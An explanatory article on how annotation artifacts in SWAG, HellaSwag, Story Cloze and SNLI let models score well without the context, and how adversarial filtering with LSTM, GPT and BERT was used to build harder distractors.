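# Dataset artifacts in SWAG, HellaSwag and similar commonsense benchmarks, and how language-model scoring exposes them

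## Multiple-choice commonsense tests and the clues hidden in their answers

SWAG and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning for language models. Each item consists of a short text and four possible continuations, and the task is to pick the one that makes sense. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published SWAG in 2018 and a harder successor, HellaSwag, in 2019. People find both tests easy. In both datasets, though, a language model wrote most of the wrong continuations, and machine-written text differs from human writing in ways that a program can detect. The program can therefore often pick the right continuation without reading the text before it, in which case its score is not good evidence of common sense.

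### The format of an item

The first example in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The four possible endings are "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll", "smiles with someone as the music plays", "is in the crowd, watching the dancers" and "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

The opening text is the *context*. The option the dataset marks as correct, here the one about the keys, is the *gold answer*, and the other three are *distractors*. Random guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, which is the *chance level*.

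The context does not mention keys or fingers, so a reader has to pick the gold answer by knowing that people who sit down at a piano on a stage are usually about to play it. The distractors mention related things (a bench, music, an audience) but do not fit the situation. SWAG contains about 113,000 such items, built from pairs of consecutive video captions, and in most of them the gold answer is the caption that came next. On a sample of 100 questions, a majority vote of five crowd workers matched the gold answer 88% of the time.

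### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number between 0 and 1 for every token that could come next, and these numbers add up to 1. After "nervously sets her fingers on the", a good model gives "keys" a high probability and "spaghetti" a tiny one. The probability of a whole passage follows by multiplication, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out with the chain rule:

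P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Developers first *pretrain* a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability (*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). A researcher can then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on labelled examples, such as thousands of SWAG items with the gold answer marked. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) describes fine-tuning as the quick way to adapt a pretrained model to a new task, and contrasts it with GPT-3, which could do many tasks without it. In *zero-shot* use, the model gets no examples, and the prompt only states or implies the task (*A Philosophical Introduction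 to Language Models*, 2024). In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) use "zero-shot" differently, to describe test items from activity categories that were absent from the training items, even though they had fine-tuned the models on the rest of the dataset.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use any hidden clue in a dataset, however trivial. If gold answers ended in an exclamation mark more often than distractors did, a fine-tuned model could learn to look for exclamation marks. A zero-shot model has not been fine-tuned on the dataset, so a clue helps it only if the clue relates to something the model already learned from ordinary text, such as that garbled sentences are improbable.

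### Artifacts and construct validity

An *artifact* is an unintended pattern in a dataset that reveals the gold answer without the reasoning the test should require. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) includes a second SWAG item, in which someone is lifting a piñata and the four options describe what the piñata does. Two of them, "bounces bigger than a third" and "slumps across his shoulder back", are barely English, so a reader can rule them out without seeing the context. That leaves "drops from the swings" and "falls on the ground", and a blind guess between them succeeds half the time instead of a quarter.

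What counts as an artifact is less clear. An ending in which somebody rides a horse using a hose is grammatical but absurd after almost any context. Zellers and colleagues give this example and concede that a broad definition of artifacts would include it. For SWAG, they chose a narrower definition and targeted only stylistic patterns.

Artifacts damage a test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Psychologists needed it because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly and check the test against it. The same is true of abilities like "reasoning" in a language model. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4%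 of the articles presented any evidence for construct validity.

Tests like SWAG define commonsense inference as judging what is likely to follow from a given situation. Setting her fingers on the keys is a sensible next step for a woman at a piano and a silly one for a woman on a set of monkey bars, so nothing in the ending alone should mark it as right. If a model still finds the gold answer far more often than chance without seeing the context, something other than commonsense inference is producing the score. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion about HellaSwag in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, arguing that a model that can skip the context needs only to choose the most plausible fragment of text. Trichelair and colleagues describe the problem as a flaw in experimental design. People wrote SWAG's right endings and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so any high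 score could instead reflect skill at telling human from machine text.

### Story endings that gave themselves away

Researchers first found the problem in datasets with human-written wrong answers. One was the 2016 Story Cloze task, which pairs a four-sentence story with two possible endings, so chance accuracy is 50%. In one story, John acts silly to get a girl's attention at work and then confesses that he wanted her to like him. The girl gives him a second chance in the right ending, while in the wrong one John "was happy about being rejected".

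The same crowd worker wrote both the right and the wrong ending for each story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Both endings had to sound sensible when read alone. Other workers then rated the completed stories, and nine simple baseline programs all scored roughly at chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, got most of the answers right without the stories by training a linear classifier on the endings alone. Its features were the length of the ending, short runs of characters, and runs of up to five words in which part-of-speech tags replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Given one ending at a time, the classifier correctly labelled 64.5% as right or wrong. In the real task, exactly one ending of each pair is right, so when both endings received the same label, the researchers flipped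 the less confident one. This raised accuracy to 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best existing system. Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel reported 72.5% from endings alone at about the same time.

A neural language model that was given the stories did worse. Schwartz and colleagues trained one on about 100,000 stories, and choosing the ending it assigned the higher probability gave only 55% accuracy. Correcting for how probable each ending was on its own raised accuracy to 67.7%.

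The stylistic differences were small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings had more pronouns, more adjectives and more uses of "and". Wrong endings more often started with a proper name, ended with a common noun and used negative words such as "hates". None of these differences would decide an item alone, but a classifier can combine many weak clues. Schwartz and colleagues attributed the differences to the writing task, because the same person writes differently when asked to produce something incoherent. They also found a sign that better instructions help. COPA, an older commonsense test with two options per item, had told its writers to be brief and to avoid proper names and slang, and the style classifier scored only 53.2% on it. However, COPA has just 1,000 items, and the researchers acknowledged that its small size might partly explain the result.

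### Entailment judged from half the evidence

The same weakness appeared on a much larger scale in data for *natural language inference*. Each item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must label the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). The premise serves as the context. The best-known dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers were shown a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

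Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier, on the hypotheses without their premises. The classifier counted words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a follow-up dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against baselines of about 35%.

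One SNLI premise shows how workers introduced the clues. In it, a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote an entailed sentence by making the details vaguer ("at least three people"), a neutral one by inventing a purpose (she sells the sticks to provide for her family), and a contradiction by adding the word "not". Thousands of workers used the same shortcuts, so certain words became associated with certain labels. "Outdoors" and "animal" were signs of entailment, while "nobody" and "sleeping" were signs of contradiction, the latter because being asleep rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length was another clue, as the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. The instructions made the problem worse, because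 their worked example used "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and a purpose clause for neutral, and the workers seem to have copied the pattern.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets with a neural classifier. It clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI. The largest relative gains came on datasets where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the task. Among the SNLI hypotheses they analysed, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Computer-generated hypotheses also contained clues. In a dataset where a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, bad grammar was a sign that the label was "not entailed". Of the sentences the classifier correctly called entailed, 88% were grammatical, against 20% of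 those it correctly called not entailed.

Another dataset in that study includes hypotheses such as that certain experts were sentient or that a campaign was sentient. The classifier got these right without the premise, as any person would, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, one that exploits regularities of the real world and is "not strictly wrong". These items still don't test inference from a premise, but the model answers them using knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the data.

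To test whether models given both sentences rely on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that fastText had classified correctly and items it had got wrong, then retrained three leading entailment models. The best of the three scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the items fastText got wrong may be harder for other reasons as well. A score of 72.7% is also far above the one in three expected from guessing, so much of the models' success did not depend on clues that fastText can find.

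The effect goes by several names: annotation artifacts, statistical irregularities, partial-input heuristics or, as in *HypoNLI* (2020), hypothesis-only bias.

### The turn to machine-written distractors

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy items can create new artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. The problem is how words and styles are distributed across the labels, not a fault in any single item. They therefore suggested, among other things, using adversarial systems during dataset construction to flag items that rely on overused tricks.

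Zellers and colleagues used a language model to write the wrong endings for SWAG, citing the entailment and Story Cloze findings as the reason not to have people write them. The model produced many more candidates than needed, and adversarial filtering chose among them. This procedure repeatedly trains a classifier to spot wrong endings and replaces those it spots easily.

The filtering was essential because using a machine to write the answers does not in itself remove clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports a later experiment in which language models wrote the hypotheses for entailment data. A classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI's test items and 88% on items written by GPT-4, so the labels were easier to predict from GPT-4's hypotheses than from the crowd workers'.

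The combination seemed to work on SWAG, where fastText scored 29.0%, only four points above chance, compared with 67.0% on SNLI. But fastText uses little more than which words and short phrases occur in a text, so a stronger model might still find clues in the endings.

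## How SWAG's wrong endings were generated and filtered

Zellers and colleagues took SWAG's pairs of video captions from two collections. ActivityNet Captions covers 20,000 YouTube clips of 203 kinds of activity, such as gymnastics or playing the guitar. The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge has 128,000 captions from film scripts and audio descriptions. The researchers used only the text, and they left out pairs of film captions more than 25 seconds apart because the later event might have little to do with the earlier one.

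A parser, a program that analyzes a sentence's grammar, split the second caption of each pair after its opening noun phrase. One pair reads "The mixer creams the butter. Sugar is added to the mixing bowl." The context is the first sentence plus the word "Sugar", and the real ending is "is added to the mixing bowl". The wrong endings had to complete the same half-sentence.

### Writing the candidates

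The generator was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of neural language model that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Zellers and colleagues trained it on books and then on the video captions. They trained five copies, each on a different four-fifths of the captions, and used each copy to write endings only for the captions it had not seen, because a model trained on the sugar caption might have reproduced the real ending.

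For each context, the generator wrote 1,023 different endings. Those for the sugar example include "is putting vegetable fruits" and "is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley". The researchers liked such endings because they tended to stay on topic while making little physical sense.

*Beam search* is a common way to choose words using a language model's probabilities. It keeps several partial sentences at once, extends each of them, and retains only the most probable results. Zellers and colleagues avoided it because its endings have unusually low perplexity, so a classifier could easily tell them from real captions.

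*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard measure for judging a language model without reference to any application. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short ending the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Picking from four equally likely tokens at each step would give the same perplexity. SWAG's generator had a perplexity of 31.2 on captions not used in its training.

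People do not write the most probable text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 Large continue passages from the web and measured the perplexity of the results under the same model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while text from beam search had 1.48. The beam-search text tended to repeat itself, whereas human writers regularly chose a less predictable word that carried more information. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) reports the same pattern in dialogue, where beam-search replies cluster at low perplexity and human replies spread widely. A filter using only perplexity could therefore separate beam-search endings from real captions.

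Zellers and colleagues say that they "greedily sample" instead of using beam search. Some random choice must have been involved, because strict greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word and would give one ending per context, not 1,023. In the GPT-2 experiment, text sampled from the model's full probabilities had a perplexity of 22.73, well above the human figure, because sampling occasionally picked a very unlikely word and the text then became incoherent. Those passages ran to as many as 200 tokens and SWAG's endings to at most 25, so the sizes of the perplexity gaps may not carry over. Avoiding beam search removed one obvious clue, but the generated endings could still be distinguished from captions.

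### The filtering algorithm

Adversarial filtering reduced the 1,023 candidates for each context to nine. Zellers and colleagues call a dataset adversarial for a given classifier if the classifier does badly on new items even after training on others of exactly the same kind. Formally, they want a high value of

I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f trained on D without item i, item i)

Here D is the dataset, N is the number of items, f is the classifier and L is its error on the item left out. Nobody can maximise this directly, because changing one item's distractors changes the training data for all the others, and choosing one ending over another is a yes-or-no decision that can't be varied continuously. The algorithm therefore improves the dataset iteratively.

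Write xᵢ⁺ for the gold answer to context i and xᵢⱼ⁻ for candidate j, where j runs from 1 to 1,023. The set Aᵢ contains the nine candidates now serving as distractors. The classifier f gives every ending a score, which is higher the more the ending looks like a real caption. Each round goes as follows:

1. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train f on the training part to tell gold answers from the current distractors.
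3. For each context in the test part, find the easy distractors, meaning every j in Aᵢ for which f(xᵢ⁺) > f(xᵢⱼ⁻).
4. Replace two of the easy distractors with harder candidates. A candidate k from outside Aᵢ can replace distractor j if f(xᵢₖ⁻) > f(xᵢⱼ⁻).
5. Begin again with a new random split, and stop when further rounds no longer change the result.

The filter splits the data into training and test items because a classifier can memorise the items it trains on. If the classifier also picks out the gold answer for contexts it has never seen, it must have found a pattern that recurs across the dataset, and the filter is meant to remove such patterns.

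The table shows one round for the sugar example, with three distractors instead of nine. All the scores and the last two endings are invented.

| Ending for "The mixer creams the butter. Sugar" | Invented score | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl | 0.70 | gold answer | gold answer |
| is placed in the oven | 0.62 | distractor | distractor |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | 0.25 | distractor | removed |
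| is putting vegetable fruits | 0.08 | distractor | removed |
| is put on top of the vegetables | 0.74 | unused | distractor |
| is poured over the dog | 0.41 | unused | distractor |
| is the bowl of the is | 0.03 | unused | unused |

Before the round, the gold answer has the highest score, so the classifier gets the item right and all three distractors count as easy. The algorithm replaces two of them, in this example the two with the lowest scores. The vegetables ending (0.74) replaces the one scoring 0.08, and the dog ending (0.41) replaces the one scoring 0.25. The same classifier would now score the vegetables ending highest and get the item wrong. In the next round, a new classifier trains on the altered dataset, where some of the old clues no longer work, and all the scores change.

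The dog ending becomes a distractor even though it still scores below the gold answer. In their text, Zellers and colleagues describe replacement endings as ones the classifier misclassifies, but their printed algorithm requires only that a replacement score higher than the distractor it replaces.

The procedure does not check that a distractor is wrong. If the generator had written "is poured into the bowl", the classifier might have scored it as highly as the real ending, and the algorithm would have used it as a distractor. This is one reason the researchers needed people to check the results.

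### Four filter models

The classifier f was a combination of four small models, each suited to a different kind of stylistic clue:

- A simple neural network received perplexities and the lengths of the context and the ending.
- A bag-of-words model averaged numerical representations of the words in the second sentence, ignoring their order.
- A convolutional network looked for telling phrases of two to five words in the second sentence.
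- An LSTM read the second sentence with everything but the 100 most common words replaced by part-of-speech tags, so that it saw mostly grammar.

The last of these resembles the classifier that had succeeded on the Story Cloze endings. Roy Schwartz, who led that study, was also an author of SWAG. Another small network combined the four models' outputs, and the researchers trained the whole ensemble together in each round.

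The perplexity network's inputs included the perplexity of the context alone, of the ending alone, of the ending given the context, and of the context given the ending. These values were computed using the generator and a matching model that processed text backwards. The network also received the probability of the ending's last token, because some generated endings hit the 25-token limit and broke off unnaturally. Since all these figures came from the language model that generated the endings, the filter could make distractors and gold answers equally probable under that model, but one group might still be more probable under a different language model.

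To save computing time, Zellers and colleagues used only the perplexity network for the first 100 rounds. That network came to mistake the endings it chose for gold answers, but the full ensemble could still identify the gold answers about as well as before. The ensemble's accuracy started at around 60%, dropped substantially only after the other three models joined the filtering, and ended close to chance. With one gold answer among ten endings, chance at this stage would be 10%, not 25%, so the starting accuracy was further above chance than it looks.

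Matching the distractors to real captions in probability therefore did not match them in vocabulary or grammar. The researchers had seen a hint of this earlier, when they tried to select distractors with simple perplexity-based rules and found that the results could still be exploited. The finished filter has a similar limitation, because near-chance accuracy for these four models means only that they can't find the remaining clues, and none of them was a large pretrained model.

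### What the crowd workers changed

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each context with six endings: the real one and five of the nine that remained after filtering. They rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and chose the best and second best. In an example from the instructions, someone sits on a fence, talking to the camera and pointing out horses. "Is shown riding a horse" is the best ending, "stands in front of a podium" is likely but second best, and ", the horse in a plaza field" is gibberish.

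The workers put the real ending in their top two 73.7% of the time, and in those cases the researchers kept it as the gold answer. The researchers dropped any generated ending that a worker had called gibberish or placed in the top two. If too few usable endings remained, or if a worker had ranked a generated ending above the real one, they could substitute other endings that had passed the filter and have workers judge the item again.

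| Workers' judgement | Real endings | Generated endings |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 80.3% | 33.3% |
| Unlikely | 19.0% | 57.5% |
| Gibberish | 0.7% | 9.1% |

These figures are for endings that had already passed the filter. Workers were still 13 times as likely to call a generated ending gibberish as a real one, so the four models had missed some differences that people notice immediately. Workers also found a third of the generated endings likely, and some of those would have been unfair as wrong answers.

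When a worker ranked a generated ending best and the real one second, Zellers and colleagues made an extra question with the generated ending as the gold answer and other generated endings as distractors. These make up 25,618 of SWAG's 113,557 questions. A model can't solve them by telling human from machine writing, because all four options are machine-generated. But the researchers added these questions only to the training data. In the validation and test questions, which produce the published scores, the gold answer is always a real caption.

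Checking the items cost about $23,000, or 20 cents each. Several workers judged each of the first 1,000 items, and pairs of workers agreed 72% of the time on whether an ending was best, second best or neither. The researchers considered this high enough to use one worker for each of the remaining 112,000 items. They screened the workers beforehand and removed those who too often rejected the real endings.

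Human checking may also have undone some of the filtering. Workers removed the distractors that people found most convincing, and where four usable distractors remained, the researchers set aside the one rated most likely. This made the gold answers more trustworthy but left the more obviously wrong endings, and the researchers did not run the filter again. They did check whether the workers had reintroduced a difference in length between correct and wrong endings. Always choosing the shortest ending scored 27.0% on the test questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so that clue at least was almost absent.

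### Scores at release

Zellers and colleagues released 73,000 questions for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing, and kept the test answers private. They trained several models on SWAG, some with the context and some without. The table shows test accuracy for three of these models, trained only on questions whose gold answer was a real caption.

| Model | Ending only | Noun phrase and ending | Full context and ending |
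|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with GloVe | 31.8% | 32.4% | 43.6% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| ESIM with ELMo | not tested | 45.7% | 59.2% |

GloVe and ELMo turn words into numbers. GloVe gives each word one fixed set of numbers, while ELMo uses a pretrained language model, so a word's numbers depend on the sentence around it. ESIM, a model designed for entailment data, compares two pieces of text.

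The best ending-only classifier, an LSTM with ELMo, scored 42.9%, which is 18 points above chance. The best model with the full context, ESIM, scored 59.2%, or 34 points above chance. About half of ESIM's advantage over guessing was therefore available from the endings alone. This does not prove that ESIM got its score that way, but the context clearly contributed less to accuracy than a reader would assume from the 59.2% alone.

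The GloVe and ELMo LSTMs trained on the same questions and saw the same endings, but the ELMo model scored 11 points higher when given only the endings. The filter, which had no ELMo features, had left clues in the data that a model needed a better representation of language to find.

People did far better than any of the models. On 100 questions, a single crowd worker scored 82.8%, the paper's first author 85%, and the vote of five crowd workers 88%. Zellers and colleagues took the gap between people and models as evidence that SWAG was a hard test of common sense for machines.

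The SWAG paper's error analysis gives some reason for caution about the quality of the wrong endings. Workers looked at 100 questions that ESIM with ELMo had answered wrongly and explained why the gold answer was better than the model's choice. Just over half of their reasons were that the gold answer suited the situation better. In one such item, an old man rides a small bumper car, and the model chose an ending in which "several people" get in the parking lot over the gold ending, in which they get stuck with other bumper cars. But 18.1% of the reasons were that the wrong ending was badly formed, and another 14.4% were that it was implausible in any context, so nearly a third did not depend on the context. These were endings the model had chosen over the gold answer, and the wrong endings it did not choose may well have included more with the same faults. For example, one of those endings,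 for a man pouring raw egg into a pan, was "swirls the stir under the adhesive".

Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their purely stylistic filter looked mostly at the second sentence and let through absurdities such as the horse ridden with a hose. They wrote that "subtle artifacts still likely remain" and thought that their better models, especially those with ELMo, were already using them. They proposed running the filter again as stronger language models became available. This soon became necessary when BERT, a new pretrained model, scored over 86% on SWAG, almost matching people.

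## Why SWAG failed and how HellaSwag was built to replace it

BERT appeared in October 2018, two months after SWAG. Researchers at Google had pretrained it on books and Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. *BERT* (2018) reports that the larger version, BERT-Large, scored 86.3% on SWAG's test questions after fine-tuning on the training questions. The best model at SWAG's release had scored 59.2%, and GPT, an OpenAI language model from earlier in 2018, scored 78.0%.

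Metz (2018) covered the result for The New York Times in *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told him that machines were still far from human common sense, even though BERT had passed the institute's test. If Etzioni was right, BERT must have been picking the right endings some other way. Zellers and colleagues investigated how in *HellaSwag*.

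### What BERT learned from the questions

The HellaSwag paper first varied the number of SWAG questions used to train BERT-Large. With only 64, BERT-Large beat the 59% that ESIM with ELMo had reached using the whole training set, but it needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. A person with common sense doesn't need thousands of examples to understand the task, so BERT was probably learning something about the dataset itself. This is only a hint, since fine-tuning may need many examples for other reasons.

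In a second, more direct experiment, Zellers and colleagues made altered versions of SWAG, then trained and tested BERT on each. They removed the context in one version and shuffled the words of every ending in another, so that "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" might become "keys her on sets the nervously fingers". A third version combined the two changes.

| What BERT-Large was given | Validation accuracy |
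|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Context and endings with shuffled words | less than 10 points lower |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with shuffled words | 60.4% |

Removing the context lowered BERT's accuracy by 11.9 points, so the ending-only classifier kept about four-fifths of BERT's advantage over guessing, compared with about half for the best models at SWAG's release. In the last row, BERT saw only the four endings, with the words in each shuffled, and still picked the right one in most cases. It even beat the 59.2% that ESIM had scored with complete questions. BERT had never seen shuffled text in pretraining, so it must have adapted quickly, and Zellers and colleagues concluded that it mostly learned which words and styles mark an ending as human or machine-written.

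Two other groups got similar results. In tests by Trichelair and colleagues, BERT scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, so it again kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT-Large scored 74.9% when trained without the first sentence of each item, almost exactly the figure in *HellaSwag*.

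Sugawara and colleagues provide evidence that a model trained on complete questions uses the same clues as one trained only on endings, which ending-only scores alone do not prove. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on complete SWAG questions, and it scored 85.4%. When they hid the first sentence only at test time, it still scored 71.7%, and with only the options it scored 62.1%. Since the model was never trained without the context, it must have learned much of its ability to judge endings from complete questions.

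The context did add 10.9 points, however, which Trichelair and colleagues took as a sign that BERT had some understanding of the situations. Word order in the context mattered very little. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words in both training and testing, BERT scored 83.6%, less than two points below its normal score. Most of the information BERT took from the context seems to have been which words appeared in it.

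Trichelair and colleagues looked through the data and found clues in the machine-written endings, which repeated words and had other recognisable patterns. LSTM language models are known for repetition and lack of variety. In one sample item from the SWAG paper, a woman is blow-drying a dog, and in one of the wrong endings the dog "walks into frame and walks towards the dog". Another wrong ending mentions the woman's face twice. The four small models in SWAG's filter had evidently missed many such endings.

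### Filtering the endings again with BERT

The obvious remedy was to rerun the filter with a stronger model, as Zellers and colleagues had proposed in the SWAG paper. They did this in *HellaSwag* with BERT-Large, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model in every round. They measured its accuracy on four options, so chance was 25%.

The HellaSwag paper ran adversarial filtering against BERT twice on video captions from ActivityNet, once with candidate endings from SWAG's LSTM and once with endings from a fine-tuned GPT. With the LSTM's endings, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, far above chance, however many endings were replaced. With GPT's endings, it fell below 30%.

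Since the filter was the same in both runs, the difference came from the generator. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given. If a few of the candidates for a context contain a clue, the filter discards them and keeps the rest. But if nearly all of the LSTM's endings differ from human writing in some way that BERT can detect, replacing one with another doesn't help. SWAG could therefore have been easy even with a much better filter.

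Sugawara and colleagues suspected a different cause. SWAG's LSTM and BERT had both trained on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and they thought this overlap might have given BERT information about the endings. They did not test the idea. The GPT run is evidence against it as the main explanation, because GPT had also trained on BookCorpus, yet BERT could hardly tell GPT's endings from real captions after filtering.

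A better generator still needs a filter. The entailment experiment with GPT-4 showed that unfiltered text from a strong model can contain even more clues than human writing. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* adds that classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did well on those of other language models, which suggests that their writing has similar patterns. Hard distractors require a generator whose output is sometimes indistinguishable from human writing and a filter good enough to find those cases.

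### The construction of HellaSwag

HellaSwag stands for "Harder Endings, Longer contexts, and Low-shot Activities for Situations With Adversarial Generations". The new dataset kept SWAG's format of a context and four endings. It also kept the ActivityNet captions, but Zellers and colleagues replaced the film descriptions with text from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They collected 80,000 passages on subjects from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. Each passage had a context of up to three sentences and a follow-up of up to three more.

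HellaSwag fine-tuned GPT on both sources and used it to write the wrong endings. Like SWAG, it sampled words at random instead of using beam search. For the WikiHow endings it also used *nucleus sampling*, which leaves out the least likely words at each step because they can make the text incoherent. Here, those were the words that together made up the last 2% of the probability.

BERT-Large then filtered the endings in much the same way as SWAG's four small models had. At this stage, each ActivityNet context had nine distractors, but each WikiHow context had only five because its endings had to be longer and GPT wrote fewer good ones. Fine-tuning was unreliable, and in some rounds BERT learned nothing and stayed at about 25% accuracy. Zellers and colleagues skipped the replacement step in those rounds because a classifier that is guessing can't identify easy distractors.

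The length of the endings turned out to matter a lot. On WikiHow, BERT began at between 70% and 90%, and filtering brought it down by different amounts:

| Length of WikiHow endings | BERT-Large's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|
| One sentence | about 35% |
| Two sentences | about 40% |
| Three sentences | about 50% |

The more text GPT generates, the more likely it is to contain a mistake that BERT can detect. Human readers also need enough text to see that an ending makes no sense, so Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences as a compromise. They call this a "Goldilocks zone", where machine-written text is ridiculous to people but the best classifiers often can't distinguish it from human-written text.

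The ActivityNet endings were outside this zone. They averaged 13 tokens, against 41 for WikiHow, and after filtering they were too hard for people as well as for BERT:

| After filtering, before human checking | People | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 60% | 25.5% |
| WikiHow | 93.5% | 41.1% |

If people choose the wrong ending four times out of ten, many of the "wrong" endings are probably reasonable. As with SWAG, the filter could not check whether a distractor was wrong.

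Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers check the questions in several rounds. Each worker saw the real ending and five filtered ones. After each round, the researchers kept the real ending and the three wrong ones that workers found least plausible, and added two new candidates for the next worker. They weighted each worker's choices by how reliable that worker had been so far. Finally, they kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts for which workers were most likely to find the real ending. Human accuracy on the ActivityNet questions rose from 60% to 94%.

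BERT's accuracy also rose during the human checks, on both sources, so here the checks did undo some of the filtering. BERT-Large scored 51.7% on the ActivityNet questions in the finished test set, up from 25.5% before the checks. Part of that increase may be due to longer training, since Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten passes over the final data and only three during filtering.

The paper gives the size of the dataset as 70,000 questions, but the version people use is smaller. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) lists 39,905 questions for training, 10,042 for validation and 10,050 for testing, a total of 59,997.

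### Scores at release

Half of the validation and test questions came from categories of activity that also appear in the training questions, such as shaving. The other half came from categories that Zellers and colleagues had kept out of the training questions, such as sharpening knives. All the models in the table were trained on HellaSwag's training questions.

| Model | All test questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow | Familiar categories | Held-back categories |
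|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 31.6% | 28.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 33.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 32.3% |
| BERT-Base | 40.5% | 45.7% | 37.7% | 42.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT | 41.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 39.3% |
| BERT-Large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 49.7% | 45.0% |
| People | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 95.6% | 95.7% |

The human scores are based on majority votes of five crowd workers on 200 questions from each source, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse. People scored slightly higher on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, whereas most of the models scored lower. People did equally well on familiar and held-back categories, but BERT-Large scored almost five points lower on the held-back ones.

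Some of BERT-Large's mistakes look like failures of common sense. One WikiHow question is about excuses for unfinished homework, and its context is advice to blame technology, such as a crashed computer or a broken printer. The gold answer is that most people, including the teacher, have had such problems. BERT-Large gave this ending a probability of 29.1% and gave 61.5% to one in which the student "may be flying at high speed on a plane". That ending mentions a laptop that won't charge, which fits the topic, but it makes no sense as advice. In a knife-sharpening question, BERT-Large gave nearly all the probability to an ending in which someone uses the knife to smooth the stone.

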